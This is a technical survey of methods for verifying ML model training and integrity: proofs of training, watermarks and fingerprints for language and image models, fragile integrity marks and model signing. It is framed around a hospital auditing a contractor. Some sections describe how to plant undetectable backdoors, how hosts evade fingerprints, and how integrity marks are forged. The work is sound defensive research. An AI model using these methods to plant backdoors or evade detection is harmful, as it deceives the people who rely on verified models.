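The system also avoids the tolerance that caused trouble for proof-of-learning, because it runs each step in a form that can be repeated exactly. But the software that signs the records runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and make what they call an engineering assumption, that the trainer cannot forge the software's behaviour, extract its code, or modify that code without invalidating the chain of records. This assumption may not hold against a contractor with full control of the machine and enough time. Protected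 hardware could sign the records instead, but that would require trusting its manufacturer.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. For training, the proof would ideally show that the committed weights came from running the agreed procedure on the committed data. A forger would have to break the underlying cryptography, and the contractor would not have to show the hospital any weights. The hospital could check the data commitment against one it had computed from its own folder.

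Producing the proof takes a lot of computation because it has to cover every arithmetic operation. Early systems handled only very simple models. Deng and colleagues note that Kaizen, a 2024 system for deep networks, needs about 15 minutes per training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights. At that rate, the hospital's 20,000 steps would take about 208 days. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 system that takes less than a second per step for a model of the same size. They consider this too slow for language models, but 20,000 steps would take under six hours, which a hospital might well accept for a small X-ray classifier.

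Other systems cover particular kinds of training. *ZKBoost* (2026) is for XGBoost, a popular program that builds models out of decision trees. VeriLoRA is for LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang say in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds to prove each step for a language model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days.

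*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the trainer first proves that the committed weights resulted from training on the committed data. Auditors can then ask for a calculation on the hidden data or weights, with a proof that the result is correct.

Some proofs with "training" in the name don't verify how the model was trained. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. Because the auditor chooses the texts after the commitment, the trainer can't tune the model to them. Leaving out the training steps makes the proof fast. Proving the main operations that the researchers measured took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion. But a model with a backdoor would still get a valid proof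 of a good score, unless the auditor's texts happened to include the trigger.

For the largest models, a way to check training exists only as a design so far. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the trainer commit to the data, the starting weights and the model's structure, then publish hashes of intermediate results during training. An independent device would record the traffic between the computers, so that the trainer could not make up a training run. The auditor would demand proofs only for randomly chosen steps. The researchers estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, mostly from making the hardware give exactly repeatable results. An earlier estimate for zero-knowledge proofs was a factor of about 500,000. The researchers expect a working prototype to take about three years and list thirteen problems to solve first.

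| Method | What a pass supports | Reported cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Each checkpoint carries a mark computed from the previous one | Checking takes about 1% to 20% of training time | 8 billion weights, fine-tuning only |
| Choi and colleagues | Checkpoints fit the declared data and its order | Less than repeating the training | 124 million |
| Liu and Sharma | Recorded steps followed the declared procedure on the recorded data | Training takes up to 1.19 times as long | 2 billion |
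| Kaizen | Every step was correct | About 15 minutes per step | 10 million |
| VeriLoRA | A fine-tuning step was correct | About 250 seconds per step | 13 billion |
| Liang and colleagues | The finished model gets a stated score | 131 seconds per proof | 13 billion |

### Backdoors that no test can find

The hospital can't always replace these checks with a thorough examination of the finished model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that such an examination can't feasibly detect some backdoors, assuming that certain well-studied problems in cryptography are too hard for any efficient program to solve.

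One way to build a backdoor works for any classifier, and no efficient black-box check can detect it. The trainer adds a hidden part to the model that checks the fine details of each input for a valid digital signature. If it finds one, the model gives the answer the trainer wants. Only the trainer has the signing key, so nobody else can produce an input that triggers the backdoor. On every input a tester could find, the model behaves exactly like the original. Someone who could read the weights might still notice the extra part.

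Another backdoor construction also defeats white-box checks, for some simple kinds of network that use randomly drawn weights. The trainer draws these weights from a secretly skewed distribution and then follows the agreed procedure. Anyone who knows the secret can change the model's answer by slightly changing the input. Without the secret, telling the skewed weights from ordinary ones is as hard as the underlying cryptographic problem, even for someone who has all the weights and training data. The proof doesn't extend to a deep X-ray classifier trained in the usual way, but it means no one can promise in general that a careful enough inspection will find a backdoor.

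The white-box construction is also a problem for proofs of training, because every training step in it is correct. A verifier could repeat the whole run or check a perfect zero-knowledge proof of it and find nothing wrong. Proof-of-learning's statistical test of the starting weights would not help with these models, since it is just another efficient test. The trainer cheated when choosing s, the random numbers in the formula for the claim. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore say the verifier must supply the randomness or have proof that the trainer drew it fairly. The hospital could send the contractor a seed and require that the starting weights, the order of the scans and every other random choice be derived from it. In PoLO the verifier supplies the nonce, but it determines only the marks, and the trainer still chooses the starting model and the noise.

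If the contractor that trains the model also applies the mark, the mark can't reveal a backdoor that the contractor planted before marking, and the hospital can't count on its own evaluation to catch it either. A fragile mark would even protect the backdoor, since an attempt to remove the backdoor would be flagged as tampering.

Marking also gives the contractor a legitimate reason to change weights in ways that don't result from training on the scans. PoLO, for example, adjusts some weights directly and adds noise to others. If the hospital wants a mark, it should choose the key and seed itself, treat marking as another training step, and check it as it checks the others.

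## Tracing a model through fine-tuning, compression and copying

A training record ends with the finished weights, but other people change the weights afterwards. The company hosting the hospital's model may compress it, or another company may fine-tune it and pass it on. Models with downloadable weights often go through many such stages in several jurisdictions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that this makes it easier for one party to introduce a backdoor and harder to work out who is responsible.

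A robust watermark can help show that someone made one model from another, either by altering the original's weights or by training a new model to imitate its answers. An independently trained model would match the watermark only by a rare coincidence, and the strength of the evidence depends on how well the owner has calculated the odds of that coincidence.

### Bits hidden in the weights

In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) hid a message in an image classifier by adding a term to the training loss. Checking the message requires access to the weights.

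1. The owner picks a layer and averages its filters, the small grids of weights that the layer slides across an image, into a list w of M numbers. Averaging means that nobody can scramble the message by reordering the filters.
2. The owner chooses a message of T bits, b₁ to b_T, and draws a secret key X, a table of random numbers with T rows and M columns.
3. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each number in w by the matching number in row j and adds up the results. The bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative.
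4. Training minimises E(w) = E₀(w) + λE_R(w), where E₀ is the ordinary error on the task and λ sets how much the mark counts. The added term is

E_R(w) = −Σⱼ [bⱼ ln yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) ln(1 − yⱼ)], with yⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum for row j)).

Suppose bit j should be 1 but its sum is −0.3. Then yⱼ is 0.43 and the penalty is 0.85, so the next training step pushes the weights toward a higher sum. When the sum reaches 3, the penalty is 0.05 and the push is close to zero.

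The watermark barely affects performance on the task because a network has many more weights than it needs. In the main experiment, 256 bits placed 256 conditions on 576 averaged weights, and the classifier's error was 7.97%, compared with 8.04% without the mark. Writing the bits into a finished network without training it further on the task raised the error to 10.57% by the time every bit was readable.

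All 256 bits were still correct after fine-tuning, even on pictures from a different collection. They were also correct after Uchida and colleagues deleted the smallest 65% of the weights in the marked layer, and deleting 80% made only two bits wrong. Adding a second mark to the same layer flipped 30.9% of the original bits when the layer had 576 averaged weights, but only 0.4% when it had 2,304.

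Even the worst of these results would be strong evidence of descent. With 30.9% of the bits wrong, about 177 of 256 still match, and an unrelated model would match that many by chance less than once in a billion tests. But the watermark would fail the test in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, which requires 88.28% of the bits to match, a threshold set high enough to withstand deliberate forgery.

### Secret answers to trigger pictures

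The trigger set of Adi and colleagues works through queries alone, so the hospital could use it on a hosted model. The full procedure is as follows:

1. The owner collects 100 abstract pictures and draws a label for each at random.
2. The owner makes a separate commitment to each picture and each label, for example by hashing it with a random string, and publishes the 200 commitments on a time-stamped public record.
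3. During training, every batch of ordinary pictures also includes two trigger pictures with their secret labels.
4. To prove descent, the owner reveals the pictures, labels and random strings. The verifier checks them against the commitments, confirms that no label is the correct answer for its picture, and runs the pictures through the suspect model. The claim succeeds if all but a small agreed share of the answers match.

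On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the watermarked classifier gave all 100 secret answers and an unwatermarked one gave seven of them. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was 93.8% with the watermark and 93.4% without it.

Marks lasted longer when the owner included the trigger images in training from the start. When the owner added them to a finished model, some kinds of fine-tuning removed much of the mark, particularly on CIFAR-100. This difference also helps to establish who marked a model first. When Adi and colleagues added a rival's trigger images to a marked model and then fine-tuned it, the rival's mark weakened sharply while the original stayed readable.

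The test can stop working if the model's output classes change. For example, if the host retrains the pneumonia model to choose between five diagnoses, the old secret labels may have no equivalent among them.

### From matches to a p-value

Suppose a suspect model with ten classes gives 30 of the 100 secret answers. If it is unrelated to the marked model and matches each random label with probability 0.1, the expected number of matches is 10. The probability of 30 or more is

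p = Σ C(100, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(100−k), summed from k = 30 to 100, ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁸.

That is about one chance in 41 million, so a model that has lost 70% of its secret answers can still be identified with confidence.

As with the coin-flip labels in the pneumonia example, this calculation is exact if the owner drew the labels at random and the suspect model is independent of the draw. The number of matches has a standard deviation of three, so the seven matches from Adi and colleagues' unmarked model are consistent with the calculation.

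If the labels are not random, guessing is the wrong null hypothesis. An owner might choose labels that seem natural for the pictures, or pictures that most models get wrong in the same way. The water-quality keys of Hoque and colleagues had this problem. In the ten-class example, if unmarked models match 20% of the labels, the probability of 30 or more matches rises to 1.1%. If they match 30%, more than half of them would have 30 or more matches.

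The true rate can be measured directly by training several models for the same task without the mark and running the trigger set on them. If there are 19 of these clean models and the suspect scores higher than all of them, its p-value is 1/20, with no assumption about guessing. A much smaller p-value requires many more clean models. In *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark*, Karim, Feigl and colleagues (2026) had no false alarms from ten clean image classifiers, and they point out that this only shows the false-positive rate to be below 25.89%, with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% with the same confidence would take 299 clean models with no false alarms.

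Varying the key takes less compute, as with marks in training data. Karim and colleagues tried 100 keys on each clean model, and the few false alarms came from two keys. A hospital could rank the real key against thousands of unused ones, then test it on a handful of clean models to check that it isn't prone to false alarms. Some of those models should start from the same public model as the contractor's.

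The verifier also needs a threshold. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, describe three ways to set one:

- *The highest score among independent models.* This catches badly weakened copies, but another innocent model could score higher.
- *The lowest score among known copies.* This protects innocent models, but a thief only has to weaken the mark a little more than those copies did.
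- *The average over both groups.* Liu and colleagues consider this compromise the most sensible in practice.

### Early tests on image classifiers

Developers of these marks usually tested them against a few kinds of change of their own choosing. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) made a broader comparison in another *SoK*, *How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?* They tested eleven schemes, including those of Uchida and Adi, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They attacked these schemes with methods from a survey of 29 ways to alter or copy a model, some of which nobody had previously tried against watermarks.

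Lukas and colleagues counted an attack as effective if the resulting model stayed accurate and lost the watermark. Because the outcome depends on settings, they let both the attacker and the owner choose their best ones, and called a scheme robust only if some choice by the owner defeated every attack. They also recorded how long each attack took, since a thief gains nothing from an attack that takes as long as training a new model.

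None of the eleven schemes was robust to every attack. No single attack from the literature removed every mark, but combinations of attacks did, and the models remained accurate. These results show that a developer's own robustness tests are a poor guide to what an adversary can do. The tests used older image classifiers and deliberate attempts to remove the mark, so they don't measure how often an honest host would erase it by accident.

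### Fingerprints trained into language models

Trigger sets for language models usually consist of questions with secret answers, which researchers call fingerprints. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for fitting as many fingerprints as possible into a model, because a host that has seen one can block it afterwards. For each question, the method ranks the model's possible first tokens by probability, skips the most likely ones that together account for 80%, and picks one of the next three at random. Training then makes this token the answer. Because the token is unusual but still plausible, it can identify the model, and training on it does little harm.

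The random choice also limits false positives. An unmarked model can't favour all three candidates at once, so on average it gives the chosen one at most a third of the time. For M questions, k candidates and a threshold of m matches,

false-positive rate ≤ exp[−(2/M)(m − M/k)²].

With 100 questions, three candidates and a threshold of 60, the bound is about 7 in 10 million.

The researchers added 24,576 fingerprints to Llama-3.1-8B without a significant drop in its benchmark scores. In another test, they added 8,192 fingerprints, and more than 60% survived fine-tuning on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers.

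Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) got much worse results for the same method in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*. They compared it with their own design and with Instructional Fingerprinting, an older scheme that uses eight questions made of random characters. The table shows how many of five attempts to detect each method's mark in Llama-3.1-8B succeeded.

| Change to the model | Instructional Fingerprinting | Scalable Fingerprinting | Gloaguen and colleagues |
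|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 20% of weights pruned | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 50% of weights pruned | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All weights fine-tuned on Alpaca | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| All weights fine-tuned on Dolly, a similar collection | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The two papers' results can't be compared directly. Nasery and colleagues started from the base version of Llama and counted surviving fingerprints, while Gloaguen and colleagues started from versions already trained to follow instructions and recorded whether the total passed a threshold. Still, a hospital should not assume the 60% figure would apply to its own model.

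Some fingerprints disappeared even when the weights had not changed. On two of the three models tested, a short standing instruction to acknowledge the user's question before answering reduced Scalable Fingerprinting's detections from five to none.

### Signals spread over many answers

Gloaguen and colleagues replaced the fixed questions with a whole subject area, which was French in their main tests. They trained the model to favour "green" tokens, chosen by a secret key, when it writes in French, and to behave as before otherwise. To check for the mark, the owner sends 1,000 French questions, joins the answers and tests whether green tokens are unusually common. The check costs about $0.20.

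The mark remains detectable because a weak preference for green tokens adds up over many tokens. Suppose a quarter of tokens would be green by chance, and fine-tuning has weakened the mark until the model picks them 26% of the time. In one answer of 200 tokens, the excess is a third of a standard deviation, which is undetectable. In 100,000 tokens, it is 7.3 standard deviations. A slight natural preference in an unmarked model would add up in the same way, so this test needs careful calibration against clean models and other keys. Gloaguen and colleagues detected no mark in the three unmarked models.

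The mark was detected in all 25 ordinary situations tested and in five designed to defeat it. Average benchmark scores changed by at most one percentage point, though the smallest model's score on a programming test fell from 37% to 31%. Keeping the subject area secret also matters, because a host that knew it could refuse questions about it.

In *SEAL*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) tie the mark to facts the model has already learned. For a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France", they slightly change the model's internal representation of "Paris" so that it lines up with one of two secret directions, which stand for 0 and 1. The model still answers "France". They reason that anyone who alters the model will want to keep its knowledge, and will therefore keep the mark.

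After fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation or merging (combining the weights of several models), an average of 0.95% of the bits were wrong when read from the weights and 1.21% when read through queries alone. The test separated descendants from independent models perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. The query version works only if the service returns numerical scores for particular next words, not just text.

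### Marks that survive distillation

Distillation is the hardest case for a mark in the weights, because a new model, the student, learns to imitate a teacher's outputs without copying any of its weights. Ordinary pictures also don't elicit the teacher's trigger answers, so a student trained on those pictures gets no examples of the trigger answers to learn from.

Karim and colleagues therefore put the watermark in the outputs that a student model imitates. Their image classifiers produce scores for each class and the features used to compute those scores. Each output carries the same 64-bit message in its average pattern over many images.

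In ten repetitions on CIFAR-100, students that imitated the features inherited the mark in the features with 3.4% of the bits wrong. Students that imitated the scores inherited the mark in the scores with 11.1% wrong, or about 57 correct bits out of 64, which would happen by chance about four times in 100 billion. Each student carried only the mark in the output it had imitated. Tests on students with four other designs detected the mark in 39 of 40 cases. An earlier watermark made for distillation was detectable in nine of the ten teachers but in none of their students.

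Marking reduced the teacher's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. It also lowered the scores of students that copied the teacher's features by 4.4 points on a test that classifies each picture by its nearest neighbours. These results are for image models and may not carry over to language models.

### Deliberate evasion

The changes above are mostly ones that an honest host might make. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten fingerprinting methods against a host that has the weights, knows how the method works and wants to avoid detection while still giving good answers. For nine of the ten, including Scalable Fingerprinting, between 94% and 100% of the fingerprint queries failed, with little loss in the quality of ordinary answers.

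The tenth method, like the design by Gloaguen and colleagues, relied on a statistical signal in a particular subject area, and 65% of its queries failed. This does not show that a test pooling 1,000 answers would fail, because the remaining signal might be enough. SEAL was not among the ten. Dai and colleagues report that it withstood attackers who knew how it worked, but they were testing their own method, and Lukas and colleagues found such tests unreliable for image classifiers.

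Distillation marks can also fail. In Karim and colleagues' tests, one transformation of the teacher's features defeated the feature mark in all ten cases without changing the teacher's class scores. Four of five standard removal methods also erased the score mark from every student, but they lowered accuracy by 11 to 19 points.

### False claims of descent

A dishonest owner can make an unrelated model appear marked even after committing to a trigger set in advance.

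Liu and colleagues studied this problem as a dispute between an accuser, a suspect and a judge. They assumed that the accuser must commit to a trigger set, with a timestamp, before the suspect's model exists. The accuser can still cheat by choosing adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. These often fool other models trained for the same task, including ones the accuser has never seen, so the accuser can use the trigger set to falsely claim that those models were derived from their own.

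Adi and colleagues proved that nobody can prepare a key in advance that fits unknown models. But the proof assumes that a model gives random answers to inputs outside its task. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the assumption fails when the accuser chooses inputs that trigger those shared mistakes.

Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 ownership schemes and tested false ownership claims against several well-known ones. In realistic configurations, the claims succeeded against every scheme tested, on models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and on Amazon's commercial image-recognition service. *FIT-Print* (2025) found the same weakness in three methods that compare models by their answers to test inputs, and proposed a "targeted" fingerprint to resist it.

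Commitments and timestamps are still useful, and a timestamp can show which of two owners marked a model first. But neither restricts how an owner chooses the triggers, and in a false claim of this type the accuser's timestamp really is earlier.

A better remedy is to stop the owner from choosing the labels. The hospital could let the contractor choose 100 pictures, then assign the labels at random and have the contractor train the model on the labelled pictures. An unrelated model would match about 10 of these labels in a ten-class task, even if the contractor had chosen pictures that fool every model in the same way. If the hospital can't take part, a cryptographic hash can generate the labels from the pictures and a seed.

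When a mark is derived from a hash, a dishonest owner can try many seeds and keep the best, so the threshold has to be strict enough that repeated attempts still fail. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* derives its 256-bit mark from a hash of the key. A random attempt reaches its threshold with a probability of about 10⁻³⁸, so even a trillion attempts would almost certainly fail. The scheme also uses the mark to select which weights will carry it, so two owners' marks mostly occupy different weights. In one experiment, every bit of the original mark was still readable after a second mark was applied very strongly, while only 54% of the bits were read correctly for a mark of Uchida's type, which is close to chance.

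Where training clean models is affordable, the judge can also run the accuser's triggers on them. If those models give the secret answers too, the triggers prove nothing about the suspect. Gloaguen and colleagues add that an owner in court would normally also need other evidence, such as records of the training data, computing logs or electricity bills.

### Descent and integrity

Knowing a model's descent can sometimes help the hospital. If researchers discover a backdoor in a public model, that model's mark could help the hospital find out whether the contractor built on it. If the contractor gives every customer's copy a different mark, a leaked copy can be traced to whoever received it. This can work even when several recipients pool their copies to hide the source. *Scalable Fingerprinting* simulated this with 2,048 copies and found that the test nearly always identified at least one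 of three colluding recipients once the owner used more than 2,048 fingerprints.

As a check on the host, though, a robust mark detects only whether the host has replaced the model with an unrelated one. Suppose that one host in ten breaks the contract, that 30% of those use an unrelated model, and that the rest use an outdated or altered version of the right one. A test that detected every unrelated model would catch only that 30%. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a pass would lower the probability of a breach from 10% to 7.3%.

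More durable marks make this worse. If a mark survives distillation, an imitation trained on the approved model's answers would pass, although it contains none of the approved weights. The contractor could put a different mark in each release, which would expose a host that went back to an old version. But a version fine-tuned from the approved release would still carry the right mark, so the hospital needs a test that detects any change in the weights.

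## Detecting changes in a file of model weights

If the hospital runs the pneumonia model on its own computers, it has the file of weights and can test it directly for any change. The obvious test is to hash the file and compare the result with the approved digest. White-box fragile watermarking instead embeds the check data in the weights themselves. MPAI, a standards organisation, lists helping owners detect or locate any modification among its use cases for neural-network watermarking.

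### A digest hidden by histogram shifting

*Reversible Watermarking in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Integrity Authentication* (Guan, Feng et al., 2021) hides a SHA-256 digest of an image classifier in one of the classifier's own layers. Hiding the digest alters the weights, so the altered file no longer matches the digest. The watermark therefore has to be reversible, meaning the verifier can remove it and recover the original weights exactly, then hash them and compare the result with the digest.

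The technique, histogram shifting, comes from image watermarking. Pixels are whole numbers and weights are not, as *Reversible Quantization Index Modulation for Static Deep Neural Network Watermarking* (2023) points out, so the weights need some preparation:

1. The owner hashes the whole model.
2. The owner runs sample images through the chosen layer and picks the channels whose outputs carry the least information, since these should matter least to the answers.
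3. From each weight in those channels, the owner takes the second and third significant digits, with the weight's sign, and adds 128 to make a positive whole number. A weight of 0.04271 gives 27, which becomes 155.
4. The owner finds the most common number (the peak) and a larger number that never occurs (the gap). Every number between them moves up by one, which frees the place just above the peak.
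5. The owner goes through the weights at the peak in order, leaving a weight alone to hide a 0 and adding one to hide a 1.

The verifier reads the bits, shifts the numbers back, hashes the restored model and compares the two digests.

Suppose a model has eight weights, converted to whole numbers, and the watermark may be placed only in the first six. A toy digest is the remainder, written in binary, when the sum of all eight weights is divided by 8.

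| Version | Carrier weights | Other weights | Hidden digest | Digest of restored weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 5, 5, 7, 5, 6 | 12, 9 | none | 101 |
| Marked | 4, 6, 5, 8, 6, 7 | 12, 9 | 101 | 101 |
| Altered | 4, 6, 5, 8, 6, 7 | 13, 9 | 101 | 110 |
| Altered and marked again | 4, 6, 6, 8, 5, 7 | 13, 9 | 110 | 110 |

The original weights add up to 53, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 8, or 101 in binary. The peak is 5 and the gap is 8, so the 6 and the 7 move up by one, and the three 5s become 6, 5 and 6 to encode 101. In the third row, somebody has changed the 12 to 13 but left the carriers unchanged. The restored weights now add up to 54, so their digest is 110 instead of the embedded 101, and the check fails. This toy digest would miss a change from 12 to 20, but SHA-256 would catch it.

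Guan and colleagues tested five image classifiers. A single layer could hold between 5,530 and 88,474 bits, far more than a digest needs. Marking one layer changed top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's top five predictions) by at most 0.3 percentage points, and marking several layers lowered it by at most 0.6 points. The restored weights matched the originals exactly in all five classifiers, and the check detected every alteration the researchers tried.

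### Why the check needs a key

The last row of the example shows how this check can fail. After changing the weight, the attacker removes the old mark and hides a new digest of the altered model. The two digests match, so the altered model passes.

Guan and colleagues argue that their method is as secure as SHA-256 because nobody can find two models with the same digest. But an attacker who can re-mark the model doesn't need two such models. Guan and colleagues encrypt the information needed to find the hidden bits, which would stop an attacker without the key. In their scenario, however, members of the public download the model and check it themselves. If marking and checking use the same key, anyone who can check the model can also forge the mark.

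In *Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks*, Gao, Yin and colleagues (2023) give two simpler examples. An owner could set the last bit of every weight to 1. Most edits would change some of those bits, but an attacker could set them all back to 1. An owner could also store a copy of each weight's first half in its second half, but an attacker could change both halves so that they still match. They conclude that a mark should depend on both the weights and a secret key.

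With a keyed hash, only someone who has the secret can compute the right digest. This suits MPAI's use case, where only the owner checks the file. If the public will check it, the owner could hide a digital signature instead. A signature of a few hundred bits would fit easily in the layers that Guan and colleagues marked. In both cases, the hospital must get the key from a source it trusts, not from the file it is checking.

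### Hidden bits that depend on many weights

*DeepiSign* (2021) hides a secret message and a hash of that message in an image classifier, rather than hashing the weights. The verifier reads both and checks that they match. This detects tampering only if it alters the hidden bits, so the bits must change when other parts of the model do. The scheme therefore hides them in wavelet coefficients, which describe a layer's weights as a sum of patterns, so each coefficient depends on several weights.

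Abuadbba, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *DeepiSign-G*, extend the idea to other kinds of network. They replace wavelets with the Walsh–Hadamard transform, which is faster and doesn't leave half the coefficients unusable. For two weights a and b, its coefficients are (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, so changing either weight changes both coefficients. Larger blocks work the same way:

1. A secret key shuffles all the model's weights into blocks of up to 2,048.
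2. The owner transforms each block, multiplies the coefficients by a power of ten and rounds them to whole numbers.
3. The key selects about 1% of the coefficients, and one of the four lowest binary digits in each, to hold the message and its hash.
4. The owner reverses the transform and puts the weights back in their places.

The watermark did not measurably change accuracy. A face-recognition model scored 77.84% with and without it. The researchers then began training a backdoor into the marked model. After one batch of examples, the backdoor worked on only 1.5% of the test images, but 48.9% of the hidden bits were already wrong. The check also detected an edit that set 512 weights of a road-sign classifier to zero and corrupted 4.34% of the hidden bits.

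The most demanding test altered about one weight (0.00001%) in a classifier with 11 million. This garbled about 11 of the hidden bits (0.0099%), which is close to the expected number, since a full block holds about 20 hidden bits and a scrambled bit is still right half the time. A change could go undetected if every hidden bit in the scrambled block happened to be right. If each of the block's 2,048 coefficients has a 1% chance of holding a bit, the probability of this is 0.995^2048, or about one in 29,000.

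The modifications that Abuadbba and colleagues call minute were few but large, since the added noise had a standard deviation of 1 and most weights in such a classifier are small fractions. Rounding can hide very small changes. In the paper's example of how to choose the power of ten, one unit of the rounded numbers stands for 0.0000001. Changing one weight in a full block by δ moves each coefficient by δ/√2048, or about δ/45, so a change of less than about 0.000002 would leave every hidden bit intact. Such a change would hardly affect the model's answers, but a hash would detect it.

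A more practical problem is that the secret key has to be available on the customer's own computers, because the check is meant to run there automatically. An intruder who finds the key can alter the model and watermark it again.

### Locating and repairing damage

A single digest of the whole model can't locate a change. NeuNAC, a 2021 scheme by Botta, Cavagnino and Esposito, divides the weights into blocks and hides check data for each one, so a mismatch identifies the damaged block. It adjusts the lowest bits of the weights to store this data in Karhunen–Loève transform coefficients. In their survey of fragile marks, Gao and colleagues write that NeuNAC detects less than 100% of tampering, which they consider a serious weakness in a method that can read every weight, but they don't give the detection rate.

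Any scheme that locates damage has to divide its check bits among many blocks, which makes each block's check more likely to miss a change. With 8 check bits per block, a random change to a block would go undetected about once in 256 times. If an attacker damaged ten blocks, the verifier would almost certainly detect some of the damage, but would miss at least one damaged block about 4% of the time.

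The 2023 scheme by Gao and colleagues tries to locate damage to individual weights. It keeps the first 12 bits of each 32-bit weight and replaces the other 20 with check data. Some of the check bits combine a weight's leading bits with those of its neighbour in a secret order. If a weight fails its check but its neighbour is intact, the verifier can use the neighbour to recover the weight's leading bits.

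The researchers report good recovery when an attacker has changed fewer than 20% of the weights. However, the recovered bits give only the weight's sign, its rough size and two further binary digits, so a repaired weight can be wrong by up to a quarter. A hospital that repaired its pneumonia model this way would have a working model whose weights differed from those of the approved one.

Replacing 20 bits per weight also reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, the deepest classifier tested, from 73.93% to 58.27%. The researchers raised it to 74.01% by using the twelfth bit of each weight to compensate. But they kept an adjustment only if it improved accuracy on the test set, so the final figure is probably too high. A hospital would need to evaluate the marked model again on scans that weren't used in the adjustment. An earlier scheme that replaced only 12 bits reduced ResNet50's accuracy to 73.62%.

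The claim of 100% detection is also doubtful. Gao and colleagues put the chance of missing a change at about one in a million, but their published formula gives about one in 512. One of their two checks uses the remainder after division by 512, which for a binary number is its last nine digits. Taken literally, the design leaves the twelfth bit out of both checks, and flipping that bit changes a weight by up to 12.5%. A stronger hash function, which the paper mentions as an alternative, would cover that bit.

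### Signing the weights

A signature kept beside the model avoids most of these problems because it doesn't change the weights. Maruseac (2025), in *From Model to Trust*, describes the Model Signing project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which provides a standard way to sign models and works with any system for tying public keys to identities. Maruseac also proposes extending it to datasets and other associated files, with one manifest covering them all. This would be useful to the hospital because somebody could sabotage the model without changing its weights, for example by altering the program that prepares the scans, and a mark in the weights would not reveal this.

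Sentry, Gan and Ghodsi's system for checking models as they load, hashes the weights on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model. In their tests, the fastest version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on an ordinary processor. Signing took another 8.94 milliseconds and produced a record of 558 bytes. For GPT2-XL, which occupies 8,623 megabytes, the check needed 54 megabytes of extra memory.

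Sentry can sign a separate digest for each layer, so a signature can also identify which layer was changed. For a classifier with 932 layers, this took 38.4 milliseconds and added 0.11% to the storage. Sentry already hashes the weights in pieces of 8,192 bytes, or 2,048 weights at 32 bits each. Keeping a 32-byte digest for each piece would locate changes more precisely and add about 0.4% to the storage. Each digest would still be far too long for a change to escape detection by chance.

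| Method | Detection | Smallest part it can locate | Repair | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | Every change tried | Whole model | None | −0.6 to +0.2 points |
| NeuNAC | Below 100% | Block | None | Some loss |
| Abuadbba and colleagues | Every attack tried | Whole model | None | None measured |
| Gao and colleagues (2023) | 100% claimed | Single weight | Approximate, below 20% damage | −15.7 points on ResNet50 before correction |
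| Gan and Ghodsi | Any change, unless two models share a digest | Layer | None | None |

### What an embedded mark can add

Abuadbba and colleagues object to separate signatures because somebody has to distribute, store and protect them. They argue that if a signature is lost or altered, it's hard to tell whether the model is intact. But an altered signature fails verification, so the hospital would know to ask for another copy. Their own scheme needs a secret key, which is harder to distribute than a public one.

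An embedded mark, along with any training record hidden in it, stays with the model even if a website strips the signature. This is only a modest advantage for the hospital, because it can keep the contractor's signed digest in its own files. The digest also stays valid when the model is converted to another file format, as long as the conversion preserves the weights exactly and the digest covers the weights rather than the file. Sentry hashes the weights, so editing a comment in the file would not trigger an alarm.

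Repair is the one function in this comparison that a signature can't provide. The hospital can usually replace a damaged model with an exact copy. A device with no network connection and no room for a second copy can't do this, so an approximate repair may be better than none. The owner would still have to decide whether the partly reconstructed model is fit to use, and one that reads X-rays seems unlikely to be.

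These marks tolerate permitted changes less well than they appear to. *Find the Lady* notes that the neurons in a layer can be reordered with little or no effect on the model's output. Reordering changes a hash of the weights, but it would also disturb these marks, because they depend on where each weight is. Storing the weights at lower precision would wipe out data hidden in their lowest bits. *Semi-fragile neural network watermarking for content authentication* tries to distinguish malicious changes from normal ones and reports an average accuracy above 99.42% in locating tampering, but it relies on test inputs rather than marks in the weights.

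If the contract lets somebody compress the model, the hospital can repeat the compression on the approved file and compare digests, much as it could with shrunken X-rays. This works if the compression gives the same result every time. Otherwise the contractor can compress the model, evaluate it again and sign the new version.

A signature is therefore better whenever the hospital can read the weights and has a public key it trusts. It detects smaller changes, leaves the model as the evaluators approved it and can identify which layer was damaged. The hospital could add an embedded mark as a backup in case records are lost, but it should mark the model before the final evaluation and have the contractor sign the marked version.

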